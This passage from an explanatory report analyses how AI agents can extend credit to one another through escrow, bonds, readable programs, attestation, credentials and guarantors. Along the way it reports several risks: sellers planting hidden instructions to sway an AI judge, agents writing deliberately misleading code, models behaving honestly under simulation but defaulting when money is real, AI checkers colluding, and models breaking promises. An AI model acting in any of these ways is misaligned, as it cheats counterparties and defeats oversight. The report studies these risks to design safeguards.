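If a false approval would gain $100 and three evaluators face a 50% chance of punishment for it, each evaluator's bond must be above about $67. If the chance is only 5%, each bond must be above about $667. On subjective work, there may be no way to prove that an approval was false, and then no bond is large enough. Punishing evaluators only for false approvals also encourages them to reject good work.

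#### Work that manipulates its judge

A language model has to read A's work to judge it, so A can include text that influences the verdict. This might be a persuasive note about how thoroughly A checked the data, or a hidden instruction to approve the work. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted instructions changed how a prototype shopping agent ranked products.

Copying makes this kind of attack easier. If A learns which model the evaluator uses, it can run its own copy and try thousands of versions of the text in private until one works. The same text would probably fool other evaluators that run the same model. In that case larger bonds don't help, because A is deceiving the evaluators instead of paying them.

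#### Who checks the evaluator

Another agent could review the evaluator's decisions, but it might have the same blind spots. As Sun and colleagues point out, an ERC-8183 record can look identical whether the evaluator approved good work or bad, so a reviewer can detect a wrong approval only if somebody has kept the work and the agreed criteria.

A person could make the final decision. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that World Chain, a blockchain that can verify an account belongs to a human, lets a job require a human evaluator. A human evaluator costs too much for a $1 job, and may ask a language model for the answer.

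### PACT: escrow, bonds and work records together

Sharma (2026), in *PACT*, combines several of these ideas in one proposed contract system. PACT stands for "Propose, Agree, Complete, Trust". The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards, and not an adopted standard. A cleaning job would work like this:

1. **Propose.** B publishes the job and the test it will use to judge the result. Sellers send sealed bids, and the lowest bidder wins at the second-lowest price. If A bids $90 and the next bid is $100, A gets the job for $100.
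2. **Agree.** Both sides sign the contract. B puts $100 in escrow and A posts a bond.
3. **Complete.** A delivers the work, either all at once or in parts. A service called a facilitator normally releases the payment for each part immediately, but anyone who puts up a stake can challenge the work for a fixed period afterwards.
4. **Trust.** If no challenge succeeds, both sides sign a record of the completed job, which A can show to future customers.

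The contract specifies how to settle a challenge. If a computer can reproduce the work, the challenger runs it again. Other contracts rely on evidence about which program ran, on a cryptographic proof, or on a panel of jurors who lose money if they are outvoted. If B's description of the job conflicts with its acceptance test, the test takes precedence, so a seller who passes a badly written test still gets paid.

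If a challenge succeeds, the facilitator seizes A's bond and takes back any payment that A hasn't spent. A can keep the $100 payment by moving it as soon as it arrives, so the bond alone has to be large enough to deter cheating.

The bond doesn't fully compensate B either. A successful challenger recovers its costs and receives a small reward, but the rest of the bond goes to a neutral recipient. This stops B from inventing faults to collect A's bond, but it also means B loses most of its $100 if A has already moved the money. The draft only recommends immediate release, so B could insist that the payment stay in escrow until the challenge period ends.

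PACT's work records are harder to fake than ordinary reviews because each one requires a funded contract. But as with paid ratings, an agent can hire itself through other accounts and lose only the fees. Sharma recommends giving more weight to records that involve many different customers, although those customers may also be the agent's own accounts. A seller who loses a dispute has little reason to sign a record of it, so future customers should also check the facilitator's public log.

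### The buyer still has to pay first

Escrow removes A's risk of non-payment by replacing deferred payment with payment in advance. This is easy if B already has the $100. But if B can raise the money only by selling the clean data, it can't hire A without borrowing, and the lender would then need a reason to believe that B will repay.

Milestones reduce how much money B needs at once. Suppose A cleans the data in ten parts for $10 each, and each part is worth $11 to B. If B can sell one part before it pays for the next, it needs only $10 to start. A mistaken rejection also costs A only $9 of work instead of $90. But the evaluator has to make ten decisions. At 50 cents each, they cost $5, a quarter of the $20 that A and B would gain together.

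Some milestone schemes don't reduce the cash that B needs. *FileBounty* (2020) describes a sale in which the seller delivers a file in pieces and the buyer, B, acknowledges each one. Honesty is an equilibrium at every step if each side posts a deposit equal to the full price. For a $100 file, B therefore has to lock up $200, which covers the payment and the deposit.

Subcontracting creates a similar need for cash. Suppose A hires agent C to do $40 of the work. *Escrows are optics* (Genovese, Loregian and Palombi, 2021) describes a chain of escrows in which C gets paid only after A has delivered the whole job to B. If C does its part and A then fails, C gets nothing. A separate escrow would pay C as soon as it finishes, but A would have to put up the $40 before B pays it anything.

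## Letting the other side read the program that will decide

Escrow works only if B already has the $100. If B won't have the money until day 30, A has to predict what B will do then. A human buyer can describe their intentions, but the seller can't inspect the buyer's mind. B is software, so it can give A the program that will decide, and A can read it, test it or run it.

The simplest case involves no delay. Suppose A and B each have an hour of spare computing time, which is worth $1 to its owner and $3 to the other agent. Each must decide whether to give its hour away or keep it, without seeing the other's choice.

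| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | $3 each | A gets $0, B gets $4 |
| A keeps | A gets $4, B gets $0 | $1 each |

Each agent earns $1 more by keeping the hour than by giving it, whatever the other does. So both keep it and get $1 each, although they would get $3 each if both gave. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".

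### Programs that recognise their own copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a program that chooses for it. Each program can read the text of the other before it decides. One program that a player could submit has a single rule: if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect. If A and B both submit it, the game goes as follows:

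1. A's program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and cooperates. B's program does the same, so each agent gets $3.
2. If B submits any other program instead, A's program finds a difference and defects. B then gets at most $1.
3. B therefore does best to submit the original program, and so does A.

This is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by replacing its program while the other keeps its own. The two sides don't need to meet again, know each other's names or pledge any money.

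Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In the data-cleaning deal, either agent can hold the other to $0, so programs can support the outcome in which A works, B pays and each earns $10. Both agents submit the same text, which contains instructions for both roles. The seller's copy does the work and the buyer's copy pays, unless the other side submitted a different text.

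This method works only if the two programs' texts match exactly. In Filan's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, points out that an extra space in one program would end cooperation. So would rewording its rule as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate", even though the meaning is the same. Two honest agents from different developers would therefore defect against each other unless the developers had agreed on every character in advance.

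### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A less fragile program looks at what the other program will do instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate. Such a program cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

When two of these programs meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both searches for a proof succeed, even though they look circular.

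1. Suppose a proof of P exists. A's program then finds a proof that B's program cooperates, so it cooperates too. B's program does the same, which makes P true.
2. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out as well.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P itself.
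4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of step 3 uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then P is true." Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of P, and by step 2, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true. This conclusion is S itself, so we have proved S, and P follows.

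A defector can't exploit a program that cooperates only when it can prove that the other side will cooperate. If the proof system proves only true statements, it can't prove that a defector will cooperate.

A real program also has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to proofs of at most *k* symbols and proves that two copies of the program still cooperate once *k* is large enough. Earlier work reached this result by assuming that the proof system could check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove what they need for one specific system, and a computer has checked the whole argument. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code used in the check.

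They also show that this cautious program defects against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other side will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the cautious program produces the trusting one. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must take opposite actions. The cautious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, while the trusting program cooperates and gets nothing. A seller that gives credit unless it can prove that the buyer will default could lose its money in the same way, even to a buyer whose program would have cooperated with a more cautious seller.

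Proofs are hardest to find where agents would need them most. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperating by simulation

Instead of proving what B's program will do, A's program could run it and copy the result. But if B's program does the same, each starts a simulation of the other, which starts another simulation, and neither ever reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a small chance of cooperating outright. The program follows two rules:

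- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
- Otherwise, simulate how the other program acts against this one, and do the same.

Suppose ε is 10% and both agents use this program. A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs A's program again. The chain ends when a program cooperates immediately. Each earlier program then copies that choice, so both agents always cooperate. Each agent needs ten runs on average, counting its own, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5%.

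If B always defects, A's program still cooperates by chance 10% of the time. In the table above, B then earns an average of

0.1 × $4 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.30,

compared with $3 if it cooperates. Cooperating half the time would earn it $2.15. In general, a defector gets 1 + 3ε dollars, so defecting doesn't pay unless ε is above two-thirds. A loses little by being generous, since it earns 90 cents on average against a defector instead of the $1 it would get by always defecting.

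A smaller ε reduces the loss to defectors but requires more computing. At ε = 1%, A loses only one cent to a defector, but two honest programs need 100 runs each on average. If a run costs 5 cents, as it might when a language model makes the decision, each agent spends about $5 to earn $3. At ε = 10%, each agent spends about 50 cents.

Agents don't all have to use the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulating program and the proof-searching program cooperate. The proof-searching program cooperates if it can prove that the simulator will, and the simulator copies the proof-searching program, so Löb's theorem applies as before. The program that accepts only exact copies doesn't cooperate with either.

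Deals among three or more agents are harder. If each program simulates two others 90% of the time, every run starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and they multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how many levels deep the simulations go. They show that without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

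### When language models write and read the programs

People have found it hard to write programs that can interpret one another's code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code. The top three entries ignored that code and played at random.

Language models can do better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested 12 models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the programs' names and comments, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced nearly every name in the code. Newer models would probably score higher. But A loses money on the data-cleaning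 job if more than 10% of buyers default, so a 12% error rate could be too high if many of the errors were defaulters mistaken for honest buyers.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against one another. They told each agent either to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to deceive its opponent where this helped. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense. Each agent wrote ten successive versions of its program and could study its opponent's previous version before writing the next. The researchers ran the experiment ten times.

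The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, one of them planned to predict its opponent's next move while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. It intended to use harmless-sounding function names, misleading comments and an unused decoy function. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comments, and any careful reader could find the code that predicted the opponent's move. This is only one example, and a stronger model might hide its intentions better.

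In another simulation, types of agent that scored well became more common. Agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

These results are weak evidence that reading code produced cooperation, because the agents played many rounds and could also reward and punish past behaviour. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. The same problem affects a separate test in which pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The pairs cooperated in 85.5% of moves without agreeing on any code in advance. But the agents' instructions suggested copying the opponent's last move if the code was unclear, and this alone could explain much of the cooperation.

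In Glass, players describe their strategies in ordinary language instead of code. In each round, one player has $60 and can either split it equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' descriptions and decides which choice the first player's strategy requires. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to split the money only with players who would split it in return. Always keeping the money came last, and always splitting it came second to last. Two other models made the same decision at least 96% of the time.

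A model can recognise the same promise in different words, so an extra space no longer matters. But like an evaluator in an escrow, it can misread a promise or follow an instruction that a cheat has hidden in the text. Players also lose unusually little by cooperating under Glass's scoring, since receiving one share makes up for giving away about five. When two players each promise to share if the other would, their promises hold whether both share or both refuse. The model chose sharing, but two agents that each use their own model can't be sure that both will choose the same way.

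### Why a model's weights are not enough

A short program may be easy to read, but B's decision on day 30 will probably come from a language model. Its weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether it will pay. The weights wouldn't be enough anyway, because the decision also depends on the model's instructions, its memory and the results its tools return. The same model may pay if its instructions are to honour all debts, and default if they are to save money wherever possible.

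If B hands over its weights, instructions and memory, A can simulate day 30 many times. Suppose B pays in all 29 of 29 simulations. If its true chance of paying were 90% or less, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so A could be fairly confident the job is worth taking. But the simulated day has to resemble the real one. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests can't deter a program from cheating on inputs it can tell apart from the tests. B's model might pay whenever the situation looks like a simulation and default when the money is real. Many principals would also refuse to reveal their agents' instructions, and an agent that rents its model from a company like OpenAI has no weights to show.

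Duclaux and colleagues study programs that learn only part of the truth about one another. They simulated markets containing eight kinds of program, each of which cooperated only if it was sufficiently sure that its opponent deserved it. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the available information removed. In one set of simulations, where programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated market reached it. Programs that had to be certain needed complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved question in logic, but the results suggest that a little more information can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

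Reading B's program doesn't help A if B can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the data-cleaning deal, A then refuses the job, as it did in the original game.

Transparency can also help agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems assigned to check one another, which could collude if they knew enough about each other. A seller and an evaluator that can read each other's programs might likewise make a credible deal for the evaluator to approve the seller's bad work.

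### What attestation proves

Attestation is meant to stop B from secretly running a different program. It relies on a processor with a protected area that the machine's operator can't read or change. A typical check has four steps:

1. A sends a new random number, so that B can't reuse an old answer.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program in its protected area.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
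4. A verifies the signature, and checks that the hash matches the program it has read.

If the check succeeds, A has good evidence that a genuine chip was running that program at that moment. Attestation can confirm which model B is running, but A still has to work out what that model will do. The hash covers only what B included in it. If it covers the weights but not the instructions, B's principal can add an instruction not to pay. Even if it covers both, the principal can feed the program false information, such as a message that A's data was corrupt.

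A must also trust the chip. Anyone who extracts its signing key can produce false attestations for any program they like.

Finally, the program in the protected area must have sole control of the money. If B's principal has a copy of the wallet's key, the principal can empty the wallet even while the program is running as promised. The program can prevent this by creating the key inside the protected area and never revealing it.

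### Updates and successors

Both programs decide at once in the exchange of computing time, but in the data-cleaning deal, A does the work first and B's program has to stay in charge for another 30 days. If B's principal replaces the program on day 15, a new attestation will reveal the change, but A will already have spent its $90.

The chip can make such a change less profitable by locking the wallet's key to the original program's hash, so that a replacement program can't spend the money. This also blocks honest updates, such as a fix for a security flaw. The principal can still switch off the machine, in which case nobody gets the money.

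A more flexible program could hand the key only to a successor that takes over its debts. This is practical if a short, separate program makes the payments, because the old version can check that its successor contains exactly the same payment rules. The language model that finds customers and negotiates prices can then change freely. If the language model itself decides whether to pay, the old version would have to predict how the new one will behave, which is as hard as it was for A. Each successor must also apply the same check to the next, since a single version without it would end the commitment.

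B could get around this by leaving the debt with the old program and earning its income through a new one. A could require the old program to keep $100 in its wallet until day 30, but that would be a bond, so B would again need the money at the start.

A readable program can support credit without this money if B's future income has to pass through the program. Suppose B plans to sell the clean data on a marketplace that sends all the proceeds to a wallet the program controls. The program pays A the first $100 and B the rest. A can then start work while the wallet is empty. A's remaining risks are that the data sells for less than $100 or that B sells another copy elsewhere.

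### Why copying helps here

Copying makes reputations and punishments less reliable, but it makes this arrangement easier to use. Two copies of a program have the same hash, whoever runs them, so agents can compare hashes to check that their programs are identical. People have no comparable way to verify that they think alike.

Suppose a developer publishes a Tennenholtz-style trading program with rules for buyers and sellers. Once A has studied the program, it can recognise every later copy by comparing hashes. Requiring an exact match is less of a weakness when everyone downloads the same file. A can deal with an account that opened a minute ago, because A's trust depends on the program rather than the account's history. B gains nothing by changing its name, since a new account running the same program will follow the same rules, and A won't give credit to one that runs a different program.

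Two agents built on the same language model are copies in this sense only if their instructions, tools and settings also match.

A flaw in a popular program could still make many accounts default together, just as a flaw in a popular model could. Even if every copy works as intended, A needs a reason to expect that B's account will contain $100 on day 30.

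## Tying an agent to someone who can be made to pay

If A can't be sure that B's account will contain $100 on day 30, A can look for someone else who will pay. This could be the company that runs B, or a guarantor that charges B a fee to guarantee its debts. A first has to know who is responsible for which agent.

### Instance, account, weights or operator

Suppose a company runs 50 instances of one model, each with its own account. One of them, B, keeps A's $100, while the other 49 pay their debts. Another 10,000 unrelated companies run copies of the same model. Suppliers who hear about the default have to decide what to penalise. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a problem of individuation, or deciding what counts as one AI.

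They could demand that the company shut down the instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the numbered processes on a computer, which an operating system can stop one at a time. Shutting down the instance prevents further damage, but the company can start another for a few cents and keep the $100.

At the other extreme, suppliers could refuse everyone who uses the model. If each of the 10,000 innocent companies loses $10 a month, a $100 default costs them $100,000 a month in total, and the company that cheated can switch to another model the same day. Penalising a model makes more sense if the model caused the default, for example because an update made it lose track of debts. Suppliers could then lower its users' credit limits until the developer fixed the problem, which would give the developer a reason to fix it.

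A penalty on the operator avoids both problems. Suppose each of the company's 50 agents has future business worth $40, as B's deals with A are at δ = 0.8. The company then has $2,000 to lose, so it would lose money overall by letting one agent default on $100. Suppliers still have to limit the company's total debt, here to $2,000, in case all 50 agents default at once.

The table shows whether each penalty would reach the company that cheated without harming others, assuming suppliers can identify the target.

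| Fact about agents | Instance | Account | Weights | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts are nearly free | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| One party can run many accounts | Fails | Fails | Works if they share a model | Works |
| One model stands behind many accounts | Spares other users | Spares other users | Harms other users | Spares other users |
| The model can change unseen | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
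| Operators can erase memory or sell accounts | Fails | May harm a buyer | Works | Works if the seller still owes the debt |

Even an operator can sometimes avoid paying. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an agent that clones itself and takes new credentials to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its liabilities and reopens under another name.

### When a town answered for its merchants

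Medieval merchants had a similar problem with strangers from distant towns. *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (Greif 2006) describes how they traded with people they never expected to meet again, without knowing how those people had behaved before or being able to warn their future partners. Under what Greif calls the community responsibility system, every merchant from a town was liable for the others' debts.

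Greif sets out a model of the system in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. With invented figures, it works like this:

1. A merchant from Pisa borrows money in Florence, promises to repay 100 coins, and doesn't.
2. The lender spends 5 coins on a complaint to the Florentine court, which spends 10 checking it.
3. If the complaint is valid, the court impounds the goods of every Pisan merchant in Florence and demands 115 coins from Pisa.
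4. Pisa spends 10 coins on its own check, fines the borrower 125 and sends 115 to Florence.
5. Florence gives the lender 105 coins and releases the goods.

The borrower would gain 100 coins by defaulting and then lose 125, so he repays, even on his last journey before retirement, because he still has to go home to Pisa. Pisa pays if its merchants' impounded goods and future trade with Florence are worth more than 125 coins. Florence releases the goods if future lending to Pisans is worth more than the goods. Caring only about its own citizens is therefore enough to make each court treat foreigners fairly.

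The lender could lend to a borrower he had never heard of, as long as he had reliable evidence of the borrower's town and a name that the town could use to find him. Medieval merchants had no photographs or passports, so the towns provided the evidence. Merchants from the same town travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts. At the Champagne fairs, many towns had their own scribes, and a contract in a town scribe's handwriting showed that a member of that town had made the promise.

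Towns disciplined their members because a default by one of them cost the others money. The charters of Pontefract, Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to compensate any neighbour who lost goods because of him. If he refused, the town confiscated his property and expelled him. Some English boroughs paid the foreign creditor and then claimed double from the debtor.

By 1256, towns with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed this kind of seizure. Letters show that people followed these rules, which the charters alone don't. Of 139 letters about economic matters that the mayor of London wrote between 1324 and 1333, 59 mention community responsibility.

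Two honest courts could still disagree about whether a debt was unpaid, and when they did, the towns stopped trading for a limited time. Greif argues that these stoppages discouraged lying, because otherwise Florence could invent defaults and Pisa could deny real ones without losing any trade.

### Why the towns gave it up

As towns grew, citizens no longer all knew one another, so outsiders could more easily pretend to belong. Members could also deny knowing a debtor. In 1275, the court of the St Ives fair summoned merchants from Leicester over the debt of Thomas Coventry, and they insisted he had never been a member of their community. Coventry then appeared at the fair, admitted he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had claimed the debt.

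Rich merchants also had reason to oppose the system, because they had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize and could borrow on their own reputations. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it. England had abolished it for debts in 1275, but according to a statute of 1283, lenders had become poor because no speedy law let them recover their money. England replaced shared liability with individual liability, collateral and royal courts, though the old and new practices coexisted for decades.

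Shared liability may also have encouraged some merchants to take excessive risks, as Boerner and Ritschl argue in *The economic history of sovereignty*. A merchant who gambled with borrowed money could keep the winnings, while his town paid if he lost everything. Fines don't deter a merchant who expects to be bankrupt, and Greif's basic model leaves out bankruptcy.

### How far a fleet of agents resembles a town

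An operator has even more control over its agents than a town had over its merchants, because it can read their logs, change their instructions and switch off any that cheat. It also bears the loss if suppliers stop serving the whole fleet. A marketplace can hold back payments due to the other 49 agents until the company settles B's debt, much as Florence held Pisan goods.

The main difference is that Pisa couldn't close down and reopen as another town. Individual merchants couldn't easily move either, because becoming a citizen of Venice meant paying taxes there for at least ten years. Registering a new company is much quicker, so suppliers have reason to limit the credit they give new companies as well as new accounts, or to ask the companies' owners for a promise.

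The comparison with a town works badly for the users of a model because they don't know one another, can't fine a cheat and can change models within minutes. A developer that hosts the model could take the town's place by cutting off users who cheat, but it can't cut off people who run downloaded weights.

### Issuing, checking and cancelling an agent's credentials

Chan and colleagues propose three tools for connecting agents to responsible people. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company with a verified identity. A certificate records a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely humans supervise it. An agent ID identifies a particular instance of an agent and can hold both kinds of information. It can also link any sub-agents to the agent that created them.

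Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend at most one root credential for each human principal. A scheme like this could handle the data-cleaning job as follows:

1. A registrar verifies the identity of B's principal and issues the root credential. The principal uses it to sign a separate credential for B, with a spending limit and an expiry date.
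2. Before starting work, A sends B a random number to sign. This proves that B controls the key named in its credential.
3. A follows the signatures back to the registrar, and checks that the credential is still valid and that $100 is within B's limit. It also checks how much the principal's other agents owe.
4. If B misbehaves or a thief steals its key, the principal or the registrar cancels the credential.

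A has to repeat the check just before it commits to the job. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

Credentials are hard to cancel without a central service, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might rely on them. Decentralised systems therefore tend to use credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues consider a poor fit for long-running agents. If payment is deferred, the registrar also has to keep a record of who was responsible on day 1. Otherwise B could escape a 30-day debt by letting a one-day credential expire.

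A credential is also only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest sites may have had more to gain from being certified.

Agents don't yet have a widely trusted issuer of credentials. Let's Encrypt made secure web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically, but Reid and colleagues say that no organisation has the authority or funding to do the same for agents. Commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.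 In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to tell whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

Payment companies have moved faster because they already know who their customers are. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. According to Fisher and McCormack, a single mobile payment can rely on five layers of identity protection, including the bank's checks on its customer and a fingerprint or face scan on the phone.

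### A registered name doesn't guarantee payment

Even if A knows who B's principal is, the principal may not have to pay. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law rarely holds people liable for events they couldn't foresee or control. A principal is usually liable only for what an agent did within its actual or apparent authority. If B's instructions were simply to make money, the principal and A may disagree about whether those instructions covered the purchase. A can reduce this risk by asking for a credential in which the principal explicitly accepts debts up to $100.

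Another approach is to give the agent a company of its own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like other corporations, it would have a registered name and assets, and people could sue it. On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create similar "Automated Companies".

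Such a company would still need money to pay its debts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests a "digital peculium", named after the fund that a Roman slave could trade with. The owner was liable only up to its value. A modern version would require agents to have registered capital or insurance. As with a bond, this protects A only if the same money isn't also backing many other debts.

### Paying a guarantor

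A guarantor can take over this investigation. In medieval Bruges, foreign merchants rented houses from local landlords, who were liable for their tenants' contracts. A seller could therefore rely on the landlord, who was easier to find than the tenant and knew the tenant better than the seller did.

Suppose a guarantor, G, promises to pay A if B doesn't. G expects 2% of clients like B to default and to recover half of what it pays out, so its average loss on a $100 debt is $1. If checks and administration cost another 50 cents, G has to charge at least $1.50. B's profit falls from $10 to $8.50, but B doesn't have to lock up any money. The full bond in the earlier example cost slightly more, $1.84 per job, and required $111 in advance.

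If B has the cash and paying in advance would cost it just $1 a month, it will do that instead of using a guarantee. The guarantee therefore mainly helps agents that don't have the money yet.

G also has to discourage B from defaulting on purpose. If B keeps the $100 and G has a 50% chance of recovering it, B gains $50 on average. G can remove this gain by raising B's later fees by at least $2.63 a month, which costs B $50 in today's money at δ = 0.95. If G drops B and B can't buy the data any other way, B loses future profits worth $161.50. Neither threat works if another guarantor will take B at the original price, so guarantors need to share records of defaults.

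Anonymous clients are much riskier for G. One person could secretly run both A and B, pay the $1.50, invent a job and claim $100 when B "defaults". To prevent this, G has to know who is behind both accounts, verify the work, or take a bond from B. A guarantee therefore moves the problem of identity from A to G.

Copies can also make defaults harder to insure. If G backs 1,000 debts of $100, it collects $1,500 in fees and expects about 20 defaults. But if 300 of its clients run the same model and a bad update makes them all default, G owes $30,000, or 20 times the fees. G needs either large reserves or a limit on how many of its clients can use one model.

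Other businesses can provide similar backing. A card network can guarantee payment to the seller, while the bank that issued the card collects from its customer. Chan and colleagues note that an insurer could take responsibility for some of an agent's actions, and it could raise the premium after a claim. A marketplace can expel an operator and all its agents. Expulsion is a serious threat if the operator earns most of its income there, but it doesn't get A's $100 back unless the marketplace also compensates victims.

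### Privacy, exclusion and rented names

Linking agents to people creates records that others can misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use leaked logs to learn which agents handle the most money and which websites those agents use, then plant false instructions there.

The cost of identity checks falls hardest on small operators. A $50 check adds half a cent per job for a company that does 10,000 jobs, but it exceeds the profit of someone who does four. Small operators also have less choice if a few companies control access to the market. If suppliers will accept only one issuer's credentials, that issuer can charge high fees or exclude a competitor's customers. According to Fisher and McCormack, every major cloud platform now has its own identity system for agents, with no common standard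 among them.

Criminals can steal credentials or rent them. If suppliers allow $100 of credit per person, and people with no savings will rent out their credentials for $20, a cheat can make $80 on each one. Making the holder liable doesn't help much if the holder has nothing to lose. Suppliers can lower the credit limit, but this also limits honest people who have just registered.

Some of these problems are less serious if a credential can prove that its holder is unique without revealing a name. Friedman and Resnick's once-per-person certificates do this with blind signatures. In another design, the registrar records a disguised version of a secret number that the holder keeps. To join a market, the holder computes a code from this number and the market's name, and proves that the number matches an entry on the register without showing which entry. A second application to the same market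 produces the same code, so the market can reject it. The codes for different markets look unrelated, so nobody can use them to track the holder across markets.

This lets suppliers exclude B's principal permanently, but not collect a debt. If the principal would lose $190 in future business from being excluded, suppliers can safely let it owe up to $190 in total. To allow more, they need a way to find the principal after a default.

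An intermediary can hold the responsible person's name and reveal it only under agreed conditions. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet providers, which can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on China's national identity system for agents, argues that it should be possible to reliably trace an agent's action to a legally responsible person, but only after due process. The intermediary could also split the record between two offices so that neither could identify anyone alone. This protects against one dishonest office, but not against a government that controls both.

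### Where courts still matter

According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, reputation can deter misconduct and inform other traders, but it doesn't compensate the victim. If B defaults and its principal refuses to pay, somebody has to take the money from an account the principal controls or go to court. Arbitration can settle the dispute more cheaply, but if the loser ignores the decision, the winner needs a court to enforce it.

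A guarantor makes courts more useful because it can combine claims that are too small to sue over individually. If all 50 of one company's agents default and the guarantor pays their suppliers, it has a $5,000 claim against a company it has already identified. Even with a 50% chance of winning and collecting, it would expect to recover $2,500, so a lawsuit that cost $1,000 would be worthwhile.

A also needs to trust G. If G is a licensed insurer, A can rely on regulators and courts. If G is anonymous, G can put its own money in a program that pays A automatically when B misses the deadline. A then doesn't need a court, but G still needs a way to make B repay it. If G can't sue, it has to hold collateral from B or keep B's debt below the value of the business B would lose without a guarantor.

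## What language-model agents do when they promise

A supplier or guarantor that keeps B's debt below the value of B's future business assumes that B will compare the two and pay. A simple payment program would do that reliably, but a language model might default when paying is in its interest, or pay a debt it could safely ignore. In 2026, several research groups put language models into small economic games and simulated markets to see what they do.

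### Announcements that nothing enforces

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models the chance to break a public announcement without punishment. The models played six games, each only once, with instructions to maximise their own payout. In one game, a player who volunteers for a task gets $0. A player who doesn't volunteer gets $1 if somebody else does, but loses $5 if nobody does. The prompt listed what the model and the other players had announced, and the model then made its actual choice.

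On average, the models broke 56.6% of the announcements. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, the researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model would have the same opportunities to break its word.

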